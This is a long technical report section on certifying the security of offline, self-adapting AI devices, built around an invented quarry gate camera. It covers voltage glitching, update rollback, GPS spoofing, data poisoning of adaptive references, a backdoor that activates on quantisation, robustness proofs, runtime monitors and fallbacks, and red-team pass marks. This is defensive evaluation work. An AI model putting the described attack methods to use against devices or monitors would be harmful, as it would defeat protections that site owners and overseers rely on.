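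An attacker can make even hardware checks fail by disturbing a chip's supply voltage for an instant, so that the chip miscalculates or skips a step. This method is called voltage glitching. Chaos Computer Club's *Back in the Driver's Seat* (2023) announced a talk by researchers who used it to gain full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer. They could then extract code, user data and a key unique to that computer. Notebookcheck's *Tesla's Autopilot hacked by German students* put the cost of their tools at 600 euros. The laboratory should try glitching on a spare unit and report how many attempts it made, since a machine that repeats the attempt every few seconds may get past a check within a day even if only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds.

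If the encryption is authenticated, the device detects any change to the encrypted file, but this doesn't stop someone from deleting it. The testers should therefore erase the gate camera's weights and check that the barrier stays shut.

### Rolling back or replaying updates

A technician brings updates to an offline device on a memory card or a laptop. The maker's signature on an old update remains valid, so an attacker who kept last year's card could reinstall a version with a known flaw. The usual defence is a hardware version counter that can only go up, with the device refusing any update older than the counter's value.

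The laboratory tries to install an older signed update, an update meant for a different unit, and a current update with the power cut halfway through. It also copies the whole storage chip before an update and writes the copy back afterwards. If the device accepts the copy, it probably keeps its version number on the chip that the testers restored.

In 2016, Sergei Skorobogatov of the University of Cambridge showed how to get around the limit on passcode guesses on an iPhone 5c. He copied the phone's storage chip, used up some guesses, restored the copy and guessed again. The parts were cheap and easy to buy. A gate camera that locked after five failed matches would have the same weakness if it kept its count in ordinary storage.

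An attacker can also withhold an update. A connected device can check the latest version number with its maker, but an offline one has no way to distinguish a missing update card from a year in which none was issued. The maker can put an expiry date in each version, after which the device warns its owner or stops adapting, but this works only if the device can determine the current date.

### Feeding false signals to sensors

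Many offline devices get their time and position from navigation satellites, whose signals are weak by the time they reach the ground. In 2013, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys steered a 65-metre yacht off course, with the owner's permission, by broadcasting false GPS signals slightly stronger than the real ones. The ship's instruments raised no alarm, and the crew corrected for a drift that was not happening.

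Suppose the gate camera sets its clock by satellite and keeps contractors' vehicles on its approved list until a fixed date. An intruder who turned the clock back could use an expired pass or keep an outdated software version in service. The testers would send false satellite signals through a cable or inside a shielded room, because broadcasting them could mislead aircraft and other users. They would try a sudden jump in time and then a slow drift, which a simple check for jumps would miss.

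Testers should check whether the camera compares the time it receives with something the attacker doesn't control, such as its own quartz clock. If the camera accepts corrections of at most one minute an hour, an attacker would have to transmit for 60 days to move the date by one day. Europe's Galileo satellites also authenticate their navigation data, which a receiver can check without a network. However, an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, so the testers should try that too.

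### What hardware security schemes cover

Several certification schemes already examine the protections that these tests attack. They differ in how much of the product they cover and whether a laboratory tries to break it:

| Scheme | What it covers | How the levels differ |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443-4-2 | Components of industrial control systems, including embedded devices | Four security levels, for attackers ranging from careless users to well-resourced specialists |
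| SESIP | The chip and basic software on which a maker builds a connected product | Five levels, from self-assessment to attack testing comparable to that for smartcards |
| PSA Certified | Mainly the chip's root of trust, the part that holds keys and starts secure boot | Level 1 is a reviewed questionnaire, Level 2 tests software attacks, and Level 3 adds physical ones |

Makers of AI hardware already use these schemes. Industry EMEA reports on a small computer board with an AI accelerator that complies with IEC 62443-4-2, a standard it describes as covering authentication, integrity and secure communication. With such a certificate, an evaluator can concentrate on how the product uses the board instead of testing its secure boot from scratch. But the certificate doesn't show whether a patterned panel would fool a model running on the board.

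It also doesn't show that the maker switched the protections on. *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now*, a vendor's announcement of a security module for Jetson boards, says that developers can simulate the module without setting the chip's fuses, the permanent switches that lock in its keys. A product shipped in that condition would lack the advertised protection. The laboratory should check the fuses on units bought from a shop.

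Some inspections cover only documents. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes a laboratory that reviews product designs and supporting evidence from makers of robots and autonomous vehicles. An evaluator can use the laboratory's findings to plan physical attacks on a device, but not as a substitute for carrying them out.

### Why a signature does not fit a model that adapts

The maker signs the weights before delivery so that the device can later check that they haven't changed. When the device adapts, its weights change and the signature no longer matches. The maker could give the device a signing key to approve its own changes, but then an attacker who controls the device can make it sign anything. If the maker instead leaves the weights that change unsigned, anyone who can write to the storage can alter them.

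A signature also shows only where the weights came from. Huang and colleagues describe a backdoor that stays dormant in a full-precision model and becomes active when the developer rounds the weights to eight bits. A maker's signature on the rounded model would be valid despite the active backdoor.

Huang and colleagues found that research on the security of models in phones treats those models as read-only and leaves training on the device unexplored. With little help from published research, an evaluator has to reason from how ordinary data protection works and then test the conclusions.

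One option is for the device to seal its state after each update with a secret key that never leaves the secure hardware:

$$m_t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(s_t\,\|\,n_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after update $t$, $n_t$ is the value of a hardware counter that only goes up, and $k$ is the unit's secret key. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that nobody can compute without the key. At startup the device recomputes $m_t$ and compares the stored $n_t$ with the counter. The first check detects an edited state, and the second detects an old state restored from a copy.

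This requires a counter that won't run out of steps. At 60 vehicles a day, the gate camera might make 21,900 updates a year, while a counter made of fuses may allow only tens or hundreds of steps. The maker could seal the state once a day instead, but an attacker could then undo up to a day's changes. A power cut between saving the state and advancing the counter can also make an untampered device fail its check, so the testers should cut the power at many points during an update.

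| Protection | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the delivered model only | Changes to the original weights | Any change to the adaptive part |
| Seal with a unit key and counter | Edits to storage and restored copies | Poisoning, and attackers who control the code that applies the seal |
| Log of all inputs, recomputed at service visits | Edited states, once a technician checks, if the log is intact | Poisoning, and anything that happens between visits |
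| Limit on distance from a signed reference | Large changes by any route | Changes within the limit |
| Return to the signed state at every restart | Lasting damage | Attacks completed between restarts, and the benefit of adaptation is lost each time |

The methods that verify where a state came from cannot detect poisoning through the lens, but a distance limit helps against both poisoning and tampering. The limit of 0.5 that defeats the gradual attack on the white pickup's reference would also defeat an intruder who overwrote the reference in a minute.

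The distance limit works against tampering only if the device checks it every time it uses a reference, not just when it updates one. The original reference also needs a signature. Because the quarry's staff add vehicles on site, the maker can't sign those references in advance, so the staff would need their own key, perhaps on a card kept in the office safe. For a camera that has to adapt, the maker should combine the seal with the distance limit, and the laboratory should attack both.

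### What one stolen camera reveals about the others

In the invented example, an intruder steals a gate camera from another quarry and extracts everything in it. The network, the match threshold and the update rule are the same in every unit, so the intruder can design panels for all of them.

Giving every camera its own encryption key wouldn't prevent this, because each key would decrypt a copy of the same network. Separate keys do protect data that differs between cameras, such as the sealed state. With the key from the stolen camera, the intruder could forge a sealed state for that camera but not for the one at the target quarry, whereas a key shared by the whole product line would work on both. The private key that signs updates should never be in any camera. Each camera needs only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them.

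The maker could also give each device a different network. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, describe installing the same factory model in every unit as a single point of failure. They had each device retrain slightly altered copies of the factory model after delivery. Images crafted against the factory model still fooled a new copy 7 to 17 per cent of the time. At a 10 per cent success rate, an intruder who brought ten different panels would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one working, if the results were independent. Song and colleagues therefore run several copies together and treat disagreement between them as a sign of attack.

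Their figures come from tests on small digital images, with an attacker who targeted only the factory model. An intruder who knew about the defence could retrain a few dozen copies at home and look for a panel that fooled most of them. The testers should do the same, then try the panel on units they have never opened. Varying only the match threshold would help less, since the intruder could aim for a match close enough to pass the strictest setting.

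Unit-specific networks also make certification harder because the laboratory can test only a sample. If it attacked 30 randomly chosen cameras and the panel fooled none of them, up to about 10 per cent of the others might still be vulnerable, by the rule of three.

An intruder who stole the camera from the target quarry itself would learn more, because its stored references describe the approved vehicles. Staff would at least notice the theft by morning. They could fit a replacement with new keys, but its reference for the white pickup would be much the same, so they should assume the intruder knows which vehicles to imitate.

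## What mathematical proofs and runtime limits can add

Attack tests can miss any attack the testers didn't think of. A robustness proof can rule out a whole class of attacks, including ones nobody has invented yet. A runtime limit is a rule inside the device that blocks or reverses a change, whoever caused it. Both help only as far as they match what the attacker can do. Adaptation also makes a proof harder to keep valid.

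### Interval bounds

A robustness proof applies to one model and one input. It guarantees that no change up to a stated size alters the model's answer:

$$\|x'-x\|_p\le r\quad\Rightarrow\quad F(x')=F(x)$$

Here $F(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$, $x'$ is an altered image, and $r$ is the radius of the guarantee. The subscript $p$ determines how to measure the size of the change. For $p=2$, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and for $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any one pixel.

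Interval bound propagation gives every pixel a range and works out the range of each neuron's output. Suppose a neuron computes $2x_1-3x_2$, where the first pixel can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest result is $2\times0.4-3\times0.3=-0.1$, and the highest is $2\times0.6-3\times0.1=0.9$. The calculation continues through the layers to the model's output. If the lowest possible score of the model's answer is above the highest possible score of every other answer, no change within the pixel ranges can alter the answer.

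The ranges cover every possible value, but they are often too wide because the method ignores connections between signals. If two neurons always carry the same value between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but the method gives it a range from −1 to 1. These errors grow from layer to layer, so a failure to find a proof doesn't mean an attack exists. A maker can train a network to keep its ranges narrow, though *Position* notes that this changes the training process and restricts the network's design.

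### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each copy and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of their answers. The radius for $p=2$ is:

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_0)-\Phi^{-1}(p_1)\right)$$

The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability $p_0$ is a lower confidence limit on how often noisy copies get the most common answer, and $p_1$ is an upper limit for the second most common. The inverse normal function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_0=0.9$ and $p_1=0.1$:

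$$r=\frac{0.5}{2}\,(1.28+1.28)\approx 0.64$$

Smoothing works with almost any network, but it takes many runs. If a model has two possible answers and gives the same one for all 1,000 noisy copies of an input, $p_0$ is about 0.993 at 99.9 per cent confidence, and the radius is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to about 1.9. A camera that needs 20 milliseconds per run would take 20 seconds to process 1,000 copies and over half an hour for 100,000. *Position* points out that many processors can share the work, but a small offline device rarely has more than one to spare.

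The guarantee also covers only the majority answer. If a maker calculates the radius with smoothing and then ships a camera that runs the network once per vehicle, the proof doesn't apply to that camera.

### How an update voids the proof

The radius of 0.64 applies only to the weights used to calculate it. If the model adapts so that only 70 per cent of the noisy copies get the most common answer and 30 per cent get the other, the radius falls to about 0.26. Another update might change the most common answer. Nobody can tell what has happened until someone repeats the calculation with the new weights.

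Repeating the test on noisy copies after every update is impractical on a small device. A camera that takes 20 milliseconds per run would need nearly three hours to process 500 test images with 1,000 noisy copies each. A vehicle passes the invented gate camera every 24 minutes on average, so the camera would adapt several more times before the test finished.

A proof can remain valid after adaptation if it leaves a margin and only the stored references change. Suppose interval bounds show that no permitted alteration brings an image of the intruder's lorry closer than 1.3 to the white pickup's delivered reference, and the barrier opens at a distance of 1.0 or less. If the reference can move at most 0.2 from its delivered position, the lorry stays at least 1.1 away and the proof still holds. If the limit is 0.5, the distance could fall to 0.8 and the proof fails. If the normalisation statistics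 also adapt, the proof would have to cover their permitted range too.

### The dispute over robustness proofs

*Position* argues that these proofs do not establish that a model is secure. A wrong answer can be proved stable just as a right one can. At the noise level used above, a useless classifier that gave the same answer with probability 0.75 for every image would have a radius of about 0.34 everywhere. If a poisoned camera admits the intruder's lorry in 99 per cent of noisy copies, the radius is about 1.16, so the wrong decision is very stable.

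A proof may also cover different changes from those an attacker makes. *Position* shows how far a guarantee for one measure of size carries over to another. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so a radius of 0.64 for $p=2$ guarantees nothing against an attacker who changes every value by more than $0.64/\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx0.0016$, which is less than half of one brightness level out of 255. A printed panel that covers 50 by 50 pixels and changes each colour value by 0.3 produces a change of size 26, about forty times the radius. Rotating the object may not count as a small change under either measure.

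*Position* adds that an attacker who can see the radii learns where to search, so a device should never reveal them. It also warns that the word "guarantee" may lead owners to neglect other protections.

The strongest reply is that a proof rules out every attack in the class it covers, including those no tester thought of. KataGo's defenders stopped only the attacks they knew. A proof also puts an upper limit on the worst case, which no number of failed attacks can do. *Position* accepts that the guarantees do not depend on the method of attack and that partial protection still has value. It mainly objects to what people infer from the guarantees.

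A laboratory knows what its test images show, so it can count only those that the model classifies correctly and has a proof for. In the field, the right answer for a camera image is unknown, so a large radius is no reason to trust a particular decision.

Whether a proof covers every change an attacker can make depends on the product. Suppose a pump controller has a small neural network and four pressure sensors, only one of which an intruder can reach. An evaluator can use interval bounds to show that the pump stays within safe limits for any value that sensor can physically produce and every normal combination of the other three readings. That proof is better evidence than any number of failed attacks through the same sensor. For a camera, the evaluator could let every pixel inside a panel take any value, but in a deep network the ranges would probably become too wide to prove anything.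 A certification body should therefore give a proof full weight only for the attack routes the proof covers completely, and test the other routes by attacking them.

### Proofs against an attacker who responds to each update

Most proofs about poisoning assume that the attacker prepares all the bad data before training starts. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) covers an attacker who sees the model after every update and then chooses the next poisoned input. The paper presents its method as the first general framework for proofs that cover this kind of attacker.

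The model has parameters $\theta$ and updates them after each input. Each input has a fixed probability $\epsilon$ of being poisoned, and the attacker must choose poisoned inputs $z$ from a fixed set $A$. A function $\ell(\theta)$ measures how much the attacker gains from each state. The result is a limit on the attacker's long-run average gain, for any function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to each state:

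$$\text{average gain}\ \le\ \sup_{\theta,\;z\in A}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big)$$

Here $\theta'$ is the state after the next update. Over a long period, the rises and falls in $\lambda$ cancel out, so adding them to the gain at every step leaves the average gain unchanged. That average can't exceed the largest value of the sum at any single step, which is the right-hand side. Every choice of $\lambda$ gives a valid limit, but finding one that gives a low limit is difficult.

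A simplified gate camera shows how this works. Let $\theta$ be how far the pickup's reference has moved towards the intruder's lorry, and suppose that every image moves the reference a tenth of the way towards itself. Ordinary images average 0, the intruder can show anything up to 1.8, and 5 per cent of images come from the intruder. With $\ell(\theta)=\theta$ and $\lambda(\theta)=10\theta$, the expression becomes:

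$$10\,(0.9\,\theta+0.1\times0.05\,z)+\theta-10\,\theta=0.05\,z\le0.09$$

On average, then, the reference moves at most 0.09 towards the lorry in the long run, whatever images the intruder chooses, which is less than the 0.8 the intruder needs.

Bose and colleagues worked out limits for two kinds of learner. One estimates an average, as the camera does when it updates a reference, and can add random noise as a defence. They tuned the noise on ten random distributions in 20 dimensions and tested it on 50 others, where errors were much smaller than without a defence.

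The other learner is a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs. The researchers tested it on pairs of classes from three image collections, such as handwritten ones and sevens, with 1 to 5 per cent of the data poisoned. They also attacked it in three ways, and the damage always stayed below the calculated limit. In another test, the classifier learned to score how helpful chatbot answers were, using features from an already trained language model.

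*Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, an account from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers works, suggests uses such as fraud detection and image recognition. The experiments support these uses only for linear models. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks that learn throughout to future work.

At the gate, three of the proof's conditions fail:

- **The intruder's share of images isn't fixed.** With a 5 per cent chance each time, ten poisoned images in a row would almost never happen. At night, when there is no other traffic, the intruder can easily supply ten in a row.
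- **The set of possible inputs moves.** The camera learns from images close to the current reference, so each poisoned update lets the intruder show something a little further from the original. The maker could fix this by measuring closeness from the delivered reference.
- **An average is the wrong measure.** If the lorry could get in 1 per cent of the time, that would still be about 14 minutes a day, and the intruder needs only one of them.

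### Proofs for test-time adaptation

As of September 2026, there was no general proof for test-time adaptation. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists results that hold only for particular update rules, signals and data streams. Some recent work offers defences without proofs. For example, *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) compares the model's predictions on several altered copies of each input.

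*Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding whether a proposed update is better than the model it would replace. The method calculates an upper limit on the new model's error minus the old model's error. The device accepts the update only if that limit is below zero by a chosen margin, and otherwise keeps the old model.

The calculation needs more than unlabelled inputs. Ariq and colleagues prove this with two imaginary sites that produce identical images, but where the correct answer is always "no" at one and always "yes" at the other. No method that uses only the images can tell the sites apart, so someone has to check some answers or assume that the meaning of the images hasn't changed. The quarry has the same problem when the staff remove a contractor's pickup from the approved list, because the pickup looks the same afterwards.

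In an artificial problem with two possible inputs, one version of the method accepted a helpful update in all 1,000 repetitions and never accepted a harmful one. On real forest-cover data, it rejected every update, which prevented error increases of up to 2.75 percentage points but also gave up some small improvements. For image networks, the limit was too loose to be useful, and Ariq and colleagues say that a useful proof for unrestricted neural adaptation "remains open". Their method also assumes independent samples from a stable source, an assumption that fails when an intruder chooses each image.

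### A cap on how far the model can move

Since nobody can prove that every update is harmless, a maker can restrict updates. The simplest restriction is a cap on how far each weight may move from its delivered value. But even a small cap can allow a large change in behaviour. For example, if a neuron has 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, and each weight moves by 0.01 in the same direction, the neuron's output changes by 10.

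In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate caps that take this into account. They apply interval bounds to the weights instead of the pixels, and search for the largest set of weight ranges within which every possible model keeps a required accuracy on held-out images. After each update, the device moves any weight outside its range back to the nearest permitted value. The guarantee holds whatever data caused the update, including poisoned data.

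The held-out images are only a sample, so the guarantee needs a safety margin. With $N$ images and a failure probability of $\beta$, the margin is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

With 1,000 held-out images and 95 per cent confidence, the margin for sampling error is about 3.9 percentage points, so every permitted model would have to score at least 93.9 per cent on those images to guarantee 90 per cent accuracy in use.

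Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues got useful guarantees for a small network that reads handwritten digits. With a larger image network, ResNet18, they updated only the final layer after the first task. They explain that the ranges get looser as networks get deeper, which can leave the early layers almost frozen. That may be acceptable for a product that needs to adapt only slightly.

An attacker who knows the cap will stay inside it. The guarantee covers only average accuracy, so a model can meet it and still admit one particular lorry. The laboratory should therefore search the permitted ranges for the weights that bring that lorry closest to a match. This is a stronger attack than the intruder's, because the intruder can change the weights only by showing images to the camera. If the search fails to get the lorry admitted, the cap is probably effective, and the laboratory may then be able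 to use interval bounds to prove that no permitted weights would admit that image of the lorry.

A technician might also want to check that a device stayed within its cap without seeing the maker's secret weights. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a model differs from a trusted original only in permitted ways, such as by a limited amount or in a limited number of weights. Such a proof would expose a device that exceeded these limits, but not a poisoned update that stayed within them.

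### A check before the device keeps an update

A device can also test each update on stored reference inputs and discard it if the results are worse. A drop in accuracy is a poor trigger for this, because many decisions can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, Usama and Qadir (2026) report in *Where Did the Update Go?* that after a language model was updated with medical training material, its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points, yet 9.9 per cent of its answers on those subjects had changed.

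Their remedy is to compare decisions. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of input the update is meant to affect and publishes a hash of that declaration so nobody can change it later. An auditor then counts how often the old and new models disagree on other inputs, without needing to know the correct answers. When they tested updates aimed at a subject or a policy, only about 7 to 36 per cent of the changed decisions fell within the declared area. When they also trained the new model to copy the old one's decisions outside that area, they could often show, using a few hundred to a few thousand inputs, that fewer than 5 per cent of those decisions had changed.

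An auditor who may stop at any moment needs more inputs than one who fixes the number in advance. If no decision changes, an auditor who checks continuously needs about 160 inputs under Usama and Qadir's formula to establish the 5 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence, compared with 59 for a single check. Both figures assume that the inputs are independent of the update. Fresh traffic at an unattended gate doesn't meet that condition, because the intruder may be supplying it, so the gate camera would need a stored set of inputs.

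An intruder who buys a unit and copies its stored set can design poison that passes the check. Suppose the imagined camera compares each changed reference with 200 stored images and rejects it if any of the 200 distances changes noticeably. A reference consists of 512 numbers, so it can move slightly in at least 312 independent directions without noticeably changing those distances. The intruder needs only one that leads towards the lorry. Giving each camera its own secret set, recorded at installation and encrypted with that unit's key, would make this much harder.

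The check should also compare each update with the delivered model as well as the previous version. If each update may lower the score by half a point, forty updates can lower it by 20 points without failing a check. Testers should try both a slow attack of this kind and one designed with full knowledge of the stored set.

### NASA's adaptive F-15

NASA faced similar problems when it put neural networks into the flight controls of a modified F-15 fighter. The networks learned during flight to compensate for damage, such as a jammed tail surface. In test flights in 2006, engineers locked one of the surfaces and let the networks adapt (Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*).

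The design came with a mathematical proof that the tracking error and the networks' weights would stay bounded. But the networks ran on a computer with no backup, and the proof did not cover a fault that made the computer send an extreme command. The engineers therefore added safety monitors that could disconnect the networks and return the aircraft to its conventional controls.

The first monitor acted too late when engineers inserted an extreme pitch-up command. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, reports that the monitor disconnected the networks at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the monitor did nothing even though the engineers judged the response unacceptable.

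They then added another monitor, a "floating limiter", which checks the networks' commands instead of waiting for the aircraft to respond. Commands can change freely within a narrow window, which slowly moves to follow them. If a sudden large command hits the edge of the window, the limiter slows it, then disconnects the networks if it persists. Commands that hit fixed outer limits trigger an immediate disconnection. In the same pitch-up test, the limiter held the aircraft to about 2.3 g.

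The project also relied on protections that an offline product lacks. The pilot had three ways to disconnect the system, and engineers watched from a control room. The team had hoped to run a model of the forces on the airframe as an onboard monitor, but it needed more memory than the flight computer had. Bomben and colleagues concluded that it would have been too inaccurate anyway, because they had to adjust its limits after flights. A maker who plans an elaborate monitor for a small device should expect the same problems with memory and accuracy.

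Despite these precautions, flight controllers with learning algorithms had not entered commercial service by 2008, according to Jacklin's *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (2008), which gave the certification process as the reason.

### A simple controller that takes over

The F-15 design resembles the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller backs up a complex, untrusted one. The untrusted controller works freely inside a boundary, and the verified one takes over when the system reaches it. In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby compares this boundary to a guardrail and says that engineers more or less know how to certify such an arrangement. He is much more doubtful about a damaged aircraft, which may need the adaptive controller just when it is outside the normal boundary, and he thinks an automatic switch for that case is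 impossible to certify.

NASA designed its monitors to catch faults, but an attacker would look for changes they allow. The floating limiter allows large changes if they are slow, because a damaged aircraft needs them. A version for the gate camera would let a pickup's reference adjust as dust turned the truck brown, but it would also let an intruder move the reference by 0.08 per visit, so the camera would still need its distance limit.

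At the gate too, the camera has to check its limits before it acts on a match, because disconnecting the adaptive part after the barrier has opened won't remove a lorry that has already entered.

The intruder may also trigger the fallback on purpose. If the camera returns to its delivered state whenever it reaches a limit, the intruder can push it to that limit and then use a panel designed on a bought unit, because the two cameras will now be in the same state. If the fallback keeps the barrier shut, the intruder can cause so many delays that the staff prop it open.

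A better fallback would use evidence from a source other than the camera. The F-15's monitors could measure acceleration independently of the neural networks, but the imagined camera system has no second way of identifying a vehicle. The maker could add a scale under the road and a fixed rule that the barrier never opens if the weight is outside the range recorded for the matched vehicle. Engineers can verify such a rule far more easily than a neural network because it only compares a few numbers. The rule would stop a 20-tonne lorry that the camera had mistaken for a 2-tonne pickup, however badly someone had poisoned the reference, although a similar pickup would still get through.

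The laboratory should test the fallback as thoroughly as the adaptive system. It should force the switch to the fallback, repeat its best attacks there, and try to make the scale give a false reading, for instance by stopping a vehicle with only one axle on it.

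## Reaching a verdict and keeping the certificate valid offline

When testing ends, the laboratory has a list of attacks, with a score for the effort each one took and a count of how often it worked. The certification body must use that list to decide whether to certify the device. It must then decide how long a certificate stays valid for a device that nobody can check or repair remotely.

### Choosing a pass mark

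A certification body can set a maximum attack success rate, as Android and the FIDO Alliance do for spoofing. The laboratory runs a stated set of attacks, and the product passes if no attack succeeds more often than the limit allows. Laboratories that follow the same procedure should get similar figures, so buyers can compare products. A rate also suits machine learning, where the same attack may work at dawn and fail at noon. But the rate doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes, and it covers only the stated set, so a camera could resist all 14 listed attacks and still be vulnerable to an easier, unlisted one.

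Common Criteria sets a minimum attack potential instead. The minimum covers any method of attack, so a maker can't pass by preparing for a published list. The buyer can also compare the attack-potential range with the people likely to attack the site. But the points depend on judgement. The same poisoning plan against the invented gate camera scored 8 or 11, depending on how the evaluator counted the visits. Each attack also counts as either a success or a failure, which fits poorly with an attack that works once in a thousand tries. A pass also depends on how hard the laboratory looked.

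The certification body can combine the two by using the score to decide which attacks count and the success rate to decide how often they may work. For every attack $a$ that the laboratory finds:

$$\text{score}(a)\le 13\quad\Rightarrow\quad U_{95}(a)\le p_{\max}$$

Here $U_{95}(a)$ is the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the attack's success rate, and $p_{\max}$ is the highest rate the body will tolerate. The product fails if any attack breaks the rule. Attacks that score 14 or more don't affect the verdict, but the certificate should list them as residual weaknesses.

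The right value of $p_{\max}$ depends on how often the attacker can start again. If an intruder needs a month for each poisoning plan and begins another as soon as one fails, a 5 per cent chance of success per plan gives a $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46 per cent, chance of getting in within a year. A 1 per cent chance per plan gives 11 per cent. An unattended gate needs the stricter limit, and the body should apply it to whole runs, not single tries.

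### How many runs the laboratory needs

If an attack fails in all of 59 independent runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 5 per cent. The limit falls to about 1 per cent if it fails in all of 299 runs. Both figures come from the exact formula that the rule of three approximates.

The total number of runs grows quickly because the laboratory has to test each attack in each condition. Three attacks in four conditions (dawn, noon, rain and a dirty lens) make 12 combinations, which need 708 runs at 59 each. At the half-hour per simulated month assumed earlier for the gate camera, this takes one test unit about 15 days. At 299 runs per combination, the total is 3,588, which would take five units about 15 days.

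The laboratory must not pool the results, for the same reason that biometric laboratories report each species of fake separately. With no successes in 708 runs, the pooled upper limit would be about 0.4 per cent, but the limit for each combination is still 5 per cent.

A rule that allows no successful attacks can reject good products. If each attack works once in 1,000 runs, the camera is ten times better than a 1 per cent limit requires, yet it has only about a 3 per cent chance of completing all 3,588 runs without a successful attack. The laboratory can allow for occasional successes by making more runs. Two successes in 628 runs also support a 1 per cent limit. A rule that allows up to two for each of the 12 combinations would pass the same camera about 73 per cent of the time, but it requires 7,536 runs in total.

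The laboratory has to choose the rule before it starts. One success in 93 runs supports the 5 per cent limit just as none in 59 does. But if the laboratory plans 59 runs and decides to continue to 93 whenever it sees one success, a camera with a true rate of exactly 5 per cent would pass about 7.5 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent or less.

Certifiers have begun to accept statistics of this kind for AI. In an undated announcement, the German certifier TÜV SÜD says it recognises the software company QuantPi's test results, which come with confidence limits, as evidence for conformity assessment. Those results concern how well a system performs its task, and QuantPi's method does not use the model's internal parameters. A certification body would therefore still need separate results from white-box attacks.

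### What a failed attack is worth

These limits apply only to the attacks that the laboratory ran. A panel with a different pattern might work every time, no matter how often the first one failed. The only evidence about untried attacks is how well the red team searched for them, so its failure to find a working attack is weak evidence unless it reports how much time, skill and access it had.

Suppose two red teams both fail to get a lorry past the gate camera. The first team was two general security testers who spent three days at the barrier and could see only whether it rose. The second was five people, including two specialists in attacks on image recognition, who worked for six weeks with the source code, the weights and four spare units. The first team's failure shows little more than that the camera has no glaring fault, while the second team's is reasonable evidence that an Enhanced-Basic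 attacker would struggle too.

Some attackers have even longer than six weeks. Under the scoring table, a layman who works for four months with public information and ordinary equipment reaches only 13 points. No laboratory will spend four months imitating such an attacker, so it has to make up for the shorter time with specialists and inside knowledge. The team should also list the ideas it dropped for lack of time, because a real attacker could pursue them.

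The certification body can check the team's skill by giving it a unit with several planted weaknesses, such as a striped panel that always opens the barrier. If the team misses most of them, its failure to exploit the ordinary unit is weak evidence that the unit is secure. Finding them all would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the team can find weaknesses nobody had thought of before.

Patel observes that evaluators finish with detailed knowledge of where the testing was thorough and where it was thin, but that the certificate reduces this to the single word "certified". Buyers rarely see the details, so the certificate itself should include the red team's budget.

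### A certificate for the gate camera

The EU scheme already requires a fairly detailed public report with each certificate. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (European Commission, 2025), which amended the scheme, requires the report to list the evaluated components and their versions, the settings the laboratory tested, and the assumptions about how customers will use the product. The report must also describe any threats that the product does not counter and that users need to know about. For an adaptive product, it should also state what changes the product may make to itself and how much effort went into the attack tests.

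In this entirely invented example, the camera failed its first evaluation because the intruder's preparation got the lorry admitted in 41 of 100 runs. The maker then limited how far a reference can move and sealed the stored state, and the laboratory retested the camera.

| Entry | Text of the imagined certificate |
|---|---|
| Certified object | Gate camera, hardware revision B, software 2.3: the network, match threshold, update rule, adaptation limits, sealed storage and the procedure for listing vehicles, starting from the delivered state with the stated hash |
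| Security claim | No attack within the attacker's range, among those the laboratory tried or found, admits a covered vehicle in more than 1 per cent of runs. A covered vehicle is an unlisted one that differs from every listed vehicle in make, model or colour |
| Attacker | Enhanced-Basic, up to 13 points. Owns identical units, has a copy of the network and can use published attack scripts |
| Permitted adaptation | A match within 0.8 may update a reference, which never moves more than 0.5 from its signed original. Normalisation statistics stay within the ranges in the annex. Nothing else changes |
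| Tests | Three attack plans in four conditions, 299 simulated runs each, no successes; 30 runs at a real barrier to check the simulation. A red team of five spent six weeks with full design documents and four units, and found no other successful attack within range |
| Residual weaknesses | The camera admits lookalikes of listed vehicles. An expert with purpose-built equipment who opened an installed camera overwrote a reference in 3 of 20 attempts (16 points). A floodlight can make the camera refuse listed vehicles |
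| Conditions of use | At most 200 listed vehicles. Logging stays on, and a technician reads the log every six months. The site renews the camera's authorisation every 90 days. Sites that must keep out lookalikes add a separate check, such as a keypad |
| Expiry | Two years after issue, or earlier if the certification body withdraws the certificate |

The exclusion of lookalikes is uncomfortable because they are the easiest attack. Anyone can rent a pickup of the right model and colour, which would score about 1 point, so the camera would fail without the exclusion. A buyer who read only the word "certified" would not know about the exclusion. The certification body should state it on the front page, or require the maker to build in the keypad and have the laboratory test the camera and keypad together.

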